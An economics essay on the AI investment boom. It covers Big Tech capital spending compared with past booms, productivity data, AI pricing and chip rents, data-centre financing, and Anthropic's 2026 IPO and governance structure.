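Capital spending is money a company puts into long-lasting assets such as buildings and machines. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, spent 410 billion dollars on these in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion* (2026). They plan to spend 720 to 740 billion in 2026, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). In the third quarter alone they spent more than 210 billion, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which now includes the AI developer xAI, plans to spend up to 88 billion, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (2026). The five companies' total could therefore reach 828 billion.

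Economists compare investment booms by their spending as a share of GDP. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, projects that spending on American data centres, including their computers and power supply, will average 3.63 per cent of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032. EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026) gives his figures for railways and telecoms. The shares for the four cloud companies below assume that American GDP was about 31 trillion dollars in 2025 and will be about 32.5 trillion in 2026.

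| Investment | Years | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Railways | 1870–1890 | 2.24% a year |
| Telecoms and fibre-optic cable | 1996–2003 | 1.10% a year |
| Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta | 2025 | About 1.3% |
| The same four companies | 2026 (planned) | About 2.2% |
| All American AI infrastructure | 2025–2032 (projected) | 3.63% a year |

Four companies therefore plan to spend about as large a share of American output in one year as all the railways did in an average year of their boom. The comparison slightly overstates AI's relative size, because the railway figure leaves out locomotives and rolling stock, whereas the AI projection includes the chips. Van Nieuwerburgh also says he assembled the historical figures on different bases. The four companies' spending includes data centres abroad, and Amazon's total includes its warehouses. Higher prices account for some of the increase,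 and Microsoft attributed 25 billion dollars of its budget to more expensive memory chips. The projection to 2032 is the least certain figure, because it depends on which announced projects companies finish. In Van Nieuwerburgh's scenario, they never complete about 43 per cent of the planned capacity.

Heavy investment doesn't show that a company is producing for sale instead of pursuing rent. Van Nieuwerburgh cites research on how competition for future rents can lead to exceptionally large investment. Suppose five companies have an equal chance of winning a monopoly worth 100. Each can justify spending up to 20, so together they may spend 100. If they do, the winner collects 100 after spending 20 and appears to be earning a large rent, although the five companies together have gained nothing. We learn more about rent from the prices the surviving companies can charge than from the amount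 they spent.

For now, the owners are putting more money in than they take out. By Fitzgerald's count, the four companies' combined free cash flow, which is the cash they earn from operations minus their capital spending, fell from 209 billion dollars to 62 billion in a year. In the third quarter of 2026 it was negative for all of them except Microsoft.

### Testing Durand's claim about stagnation

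Durand claims that technology companies' levies lower the profits other companies can expect, so investment and productivity suffer elsewhere. He supports this with two data series for the euro area, Britain and the United States. Private net investment, which is investment minus the wear on existing buildings and machines, collapsed after 2008 and had not recovered by 2024. He says growth in output per hour of work has declined continuously since the mid-1990s.

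Fitzgerald's figures imply that the four companies spent about 250 billion dollars in 2024, or 0.9 per cent of American GDP. They plan to spend about 2.2 per cent in 2026, a rise of roughly 1.4 points. Part of the rise only replaces equipment that wears out. Alphabet told investors that 65 per cent of its recent investment in technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years, and the rest on data centres, which last between seven and forty. If everything the four companies bought lasted only six years, the extra wear since 2024 would offset about half a point of the rise, and net investment would still rise by nearly a full point of GDP.

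American net investment has therefore probably risen since Durand's series ended, unless other companies have cut back by as much. There is some evidence of weakness elsewhere in the economist Jason Furman's calculation that computers, related equipment and software made up about 4 per cent of American GDP in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92 per cent of its growth. This exaggerates their contribution, because the United States imports many of the computers, and imports are subtracted in calculating GDP. Growth was broader by the third quarter of 2026, when GDP rose at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent and consumer spending contributed as well as investment, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis.

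The rise in net investment will last only if companies keep spending more. Suppose a company spends 100 every year, 65 on servers that last six years and 35 on buildings that last twenty. In the first year, depreciation is about 13, so net investment is about 87. By the sixth year, depreciation is 65 on the servers and 10.5 on the buildings, so net investment is only 24.5. Servers need replacing far sooner than a railway embankment from 1880, which could carry trains for a century. If AI spending merely levels off, the net investment rate could fall back within a few years towards the level Durand describes.

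The productivity figures are worse for his claim. American output per hour fell by 1.5 per cent in 2022, then rose by 2.0 per cent in 2023 and 2.8 per cent in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. It rose by 1.9 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2025 and by 2.4 per cent in the following year. The bureau puts average growth since late 2019 at 2.3 per cent a year, compared with 1.5 per cent between 2007 and 2019 and 2.2 per cent since 1947. The latest figures may still change. The bureau first estimated growth in the year to the third quarter of 2026 at 2.1 per cent, in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. But the average over nearly seven years is fairly secure, and it shows that American productivity growth began to recover before the AI boom.

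It is less clear that AI makes its users more efficient. Economists split the growth of output per hour into the part that comes from giving each worker more equipment and the part that remains, which they call total factor productivity:

growth in output per hour = capital's share of income × growth in capital per hour + growth in total factor productivity

Leaving out changes in workers' skills, growth in total factor productivity is growth in output per hour minus the contribution of equipment. If owners of capital receive 40 per cent of income and equipment per hour worked grows by 3 per cent, equipment contributes 1.2 percentage points. If output per hour grows by 2.0 per cent, total factor productivity has therefore grown by 0.8 per cent. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of a job-search company, reports that total factor productivity growth slowed from 1.5 per cent in 2024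 to 0.8 per cent in 2025. Workers produced more in 2025 mainly because companies spent more on equipment and software, including AI.

Durand could cite the year of slower growth in total factor productivity to support his comparison of data centres with castles. If AI worked like a better loom, the companies that use it should eventually get more output from the same labour and equipment. One year of slower growth cannot rule that out, since total factor productivity varies from year to year and companies often take years to reorganise their work around a new machine. The gains have also not reached every industry. Output per hour in American manufacturing has grown by only 0.3 per cent a year since late 2019, which is still faster than in the years before, and it fell slightly in the latest year.

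Durand's claim fits Europe better. Output per hour in the euro area rose by only about 1 per cent in total between late 2019 and mid-2024, and European companies have not matched the American boom in data centres. Durand could say that Europeans pay for American cloud services while Americans get the investment. But European productivity growth was already slowing in the 1990s, before companies bought cloud services, so these levies can't have started the slowdown.

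### Selling AI as a commodity

Varoufakis forecasts that the makers of AI chatbots must switch from subscriptions to Alexa's business model or fail. A lamp maker that pays 20 dollars a month for a chatbot to write its product descriptions is buying a commodity. If the chatbot instead recommends the lamps to shoppers and its owner takes 2 dollars from each sale, that income is what Varoufakis calls cloud rent.

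Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has grown quickly by selling access to them. Customers pay for a subscription or for the amount of text the models process, and most of the revenue comes from businesses. By the company's own figures, its annualised revenue rose from about 9 billion dollars at the end of 2025 to more than 30 billion in April 2026. Annualised revenue is recent sales scaled up to a full year, so it overstates what a company will earn if customers leave. In February 2026 Anthropic promised to keep advertising out of Claude.

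OpenAI has moved somewhat in the direction Varoufakis expects. It said in March 2026 that it was earning about 2 billion dollars a month, more than two fifths of it from businesses. In February it had begun testing advertisements in the United States for people on its free and cheapest plans. Within six weeks they were bringing in money at a rate of more than 100 million dollars a year, less than half of 1 per cent of its revenue. Axios reported in April that OpenAI expected 2.5 billion dollars from advertising in 2026 and 100 billion in 2030.

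OpenAI has retreated in shopping, the area closest to Varoufakis's example. In September 2025 it began letting Americans buy some products within ChatGPT and charging the sellers a fee. In March 2026 it shifted its priority to helping people find products and let shops handle payment.

The forecast has not come true so far, because both companies became large by selling a service. But neither growth nor a high share price proves that such sales can cover the cost of chips and research. S&P Global's *Hyperscaler earnings quarterly* (2026) found in March that customers wanted more AI capacity than Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft could supply, but that analysts could not yet link the investment to "appreciable returns". OpenAI has repeatedly needed more money from investors, and Fortune reported in December that its revenue growth was stagnating. If subscriptions do not cover the costs, the pressure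 to sell advertisements or take commissions will grow. Varoufakis gave no date, so his forecast could still come true much later.

He may also have had the wrong customers in mind. Businesses buy a growing part of what AI companies sell, and a programmer who pays Claude to write software isn't shopping for consumer goods. AI companies could still collect cloud rent here, because an AI that writes software often chooses the database or payment service the software will use, and a database seller might pay to be chosen. Buyers would then have to check whether the AI picked the best product or the one with the highest commission.

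The big technology companies' spending gives evidence for both sides. Amazon says most of its 220 billion dollars of spending is for its cloud business, which sells computing to other companies, and it expects that business to grow by more than 40 per cent in both 2027 and 2028. Meta, which accounts for about a fifth of the four companies' planned spending, already has the business model Varoufakis describes and earns nearly all its revenue from advertising. It told investors in October that its AI system, Muse, was still very expensive to run but would become profitable as its costs fell and its sources of revenue grew.

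### Cheap models and scarce computers

Google kept its advertising exchange's fee steady for years, but AI developers have not been able to keep their prices from falling. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given test score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a lamp maker that pays $13 a day for an AI to answer customers' questions should be able to get equally good answers a year later for about $1 a day. To earn the same revenue, the AI company has to persuade the lamp maker to use 13 times as much or to pay for something better.

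Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, help keep prices down. Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best of them, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December 2026. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. A company that sells access to a closed model can therefore charge a premium for a lead of about three months, and for reliability and support, but would struggle to charge much for last year's abilities. People also switch AI assistants easily. The market for AI models is therefore much closer to competition on price and quality than online search is.

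Companies can still earn rents on the equipment that runs AI models when the models themselves are cheap. Someone who downloads a model still needs chips and electricity to run it. Nvidia designs most of the chips used for AI, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML can make. Three companies also control two thirds of cloud computing. Entry is extremely expensive. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that an AI campus drawing one gigawatt of power costs about 41 billion dollars. Alphabet alone has promised suppliers 924 billion dollars in future purchases, more than any newcomer could.

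Such a position has been very profitable for Nvidia. In the year to January 2026, it had sales of about 216 billion dollars and a net profit of about 120 billion. It kept roughly 70 cents of each dollar of sales after the direct cost of its products. Nvidia owns the designs and pays others to make the chips, so it resembles Wark's vectoralists. Its customers buy the chips with money they earned elsewhere, so some of what a lamp maker pays Google for a place in the search results now ends up as Nvidia's profit.

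Nvidia's profit may be a temporary kind of rent. The economist Alfred Marshall used the term "quasi-rent" for income from equipment that is scarce only until producers can make more of it, unlike land, which nobody can make more of. If a fire destroys half the country's lamp factories, the remaining owners can charge far above their costs, but only until somebody builds new factories. Demand for AI capacity still exceeds supply, and high profits are attracting competitors. Google, for example, now sells systems based on its own chips, and the cost of building up stock for those sales was one reason its free cash flow turned negative. If Nvidia's margin shrinks as the supply of chips grows, its profit was mostly quasi-rent, but if the margin survives a glut, the profit comes from something that competitors can't copy.

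Unlike the fields of a medieval estate, the servers in a data centre lose value quickly, and the price of what they produce keeps falling. S&P Global's *Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft charge ahead on AI capacity build-outs* (2025) noted that depreciation, the yearly charge for wear and ageing, was beginning to cut cloud companies' margins.

### Who owns the machines

Technology companies increasingly run cloud infrastructure that they do not own, although Varoufakis writes as if they own it. According to Van Nieuwerburgh, the combined capital spending of Oracle and the four large companies is likely to exceed their cash from operations in 2026 for the first time. They are therefore relying more on outside investors and lenders, who pay for data centres that the technology companies lease for long periods.

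Fitzgerald reports that Meta has committed to invest 20 per cent of the expected 41 billion dollars for its data centres in Louisiana and Texas, and will lease the buildings from 2028 and 2029. Outsiders will therefore supply about 33 billion. Meta will control what the data centres do, while the other owners and the lenders receive a large part of the income as rent and interest. The rent is the ordinary kind that any tenant pays a landlord.

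Hilferding would have found much of this familiar, although property companies and private credit funds, which lend outside the banking system, now supply money alongside the banks. This arrangement spreads gains more widely than a list of technology billionaires suggests, but it also spreads losses. If demand for AI disappoints, the lender has a claim on a building full of ageing chips. Van Nieuwerburgh warns that such debts are hard to see because they are not recorded in the technology companies' own accounts.

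The AI developers also depend on their suppliers for capital. Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic and rent computers to it. Microsoft held about 27 per cent of OpenAI after a reorganisation in October 2025, when OpenAI agreed to buy 250 billion dollars of Microsoft's cloud services. If Amazon invests 10 dollars in an AI developer, which spends it on Amazon's servers, Amazon gains 10 dollars of sales and a stake in the developer, but no money has entered from outside the two companies. Together, they make a profit only when the developer's own customers pay it more than its services cost to provide.

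### Share prices and surplus

Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, in the largest such sale on record. *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the basic offer was 980 million shares at 83 dollars each, or about 81 billion dollars. The price rose 17 per cent on the first day, which valued the whole company at about 1.75 trillion dollars. That implies roughly 18 billion shares in total, so the public bought only about one in eighteen, and the price of those shares set the value of the rest.

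| Date | Share price | Approximate value of the company |
|---|---|---|
| Offer price | 83 dollars | 1.5 trillion dollars |
| Close on 19 November | About 97 dollars | 1.75 trillion dollars |
| Within a week | Below 83 dollars | Under 1.5 trillion dollars |
| 4 December | About 120 dollars | 2.2 trillion dollars |

The company's value rose by about 700 billion dollars in roughly a week and a half, but its staff and customers did not create that much new output in that time. Share value is a price for expected future income, whereas surplus value comes from work already done. Suppose a lamp company makes a profit of 20 a year. Investors who want a 5 per cent return will pay 400 for it. If they come to expect a profit of 40, they will pay 800, and the owners will be 400 richer although the workers have made no more lamps. If that expectation fades, the 400 disappears. Marx called such claims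 on future income "fictitious capital".

By the same rule, a company worth 1.75 trillion dollars would have to earn about 88 billion a year to give its owners 5 per cent. That is nearly three times Anthropic's annualised revenue in April, before deducting any costs. The buyers are relying on a forecast that profits will grow that much, and they may be right. The prices of other AI shares are just as changeable. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the companies in the Nasdaq 100 index lost more than 1 trillion dollars in market value on 30 October 2026, partly because of worries about AI spending, although their offices and machines had not changed.

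Company accounts can mix the two kinds of gain. Amazon's net profit of 21.2 billion dollars in the third quarter of 2025 included a pre-tax gain of 9.5 billion on its investment in Anthropic, none of which was paid to Amazon by customers or as a dividend. The Bureau of Economic Analysis excludes such gains from its figure for corporate profits, which covers only profits from current production. Adding up technology companies' reported profits to measure their rents would therefore count some changes in share prices as income.

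Paper gains still have real effects. Owners can borrow against their shares, and a company can use its own shares to pay staff or buy a competitor. Investors who bought Anthropic shares also paid real money, and any of it that goes to the company can fund research and computers. When investors push share prices far above what companies earn, they decide where society's machines and engineers will go, years before anyone knows whether the profits will come.

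### Votes without ownership

Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure* (2026) describes who controls the company. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold Anthropic's stock, elects a majority of the board. On almost everything else, a single share owned by the seven co-founders' holding company carries 50.1 per cent of the votes, which leaves public shareholders almost no say. Each founder has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, and they can do so without losing that vote. Their control ends if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days.

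Suppose seven founders own 10 per cent of a lamp company through ordinary shares, and a special share gives them 50.1 per cent of the votes. When the company pays a total dividend of 100, they receive 10. If they give away four fifths of their ordinary shares, they receive 2 but can still outvote everybody else on whether to pay a dividend, so their control over the surplus does not depend on how much income they receive from it.

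Companies have long separated control from ownership. When Ford first sold shares to the public in 1956, the Ford family kept 40 per cent of the votes, and it still has them though it owns only a small part of the company's stock. Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta with less than a seventh of its shares. Anthropic's founders go further, because their control doesn't shrink as they give up their stock. Anthropic's trust is also unusual because it lets people with no direct stake in the profits choose most of the directors.

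This protects the founders against shareholders who want quick profits or a takeover, but gives them little protection from competitors. If Anthropic stopped improving its models, customers could move to another company or to an open-weight model a few months behind. Anthropic's founders answer to almost nobody inside the company, yet they still have to reinvest to survive, which is a defining feature of capitalism.

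The same separation makes it misleading to judge who benefits from AI by who runs it. The income will go to shareholders, lenders and lessors. According to the Federal Reserve, the richest tenth of American households own close to nine tenths of household-held shares, so they receive most of the domestic gain from higher share prices. Families without shares can gain from cheaper or better services, which competition among AI companies is already providing, or from higher pay, although real pay has lagged behind output.
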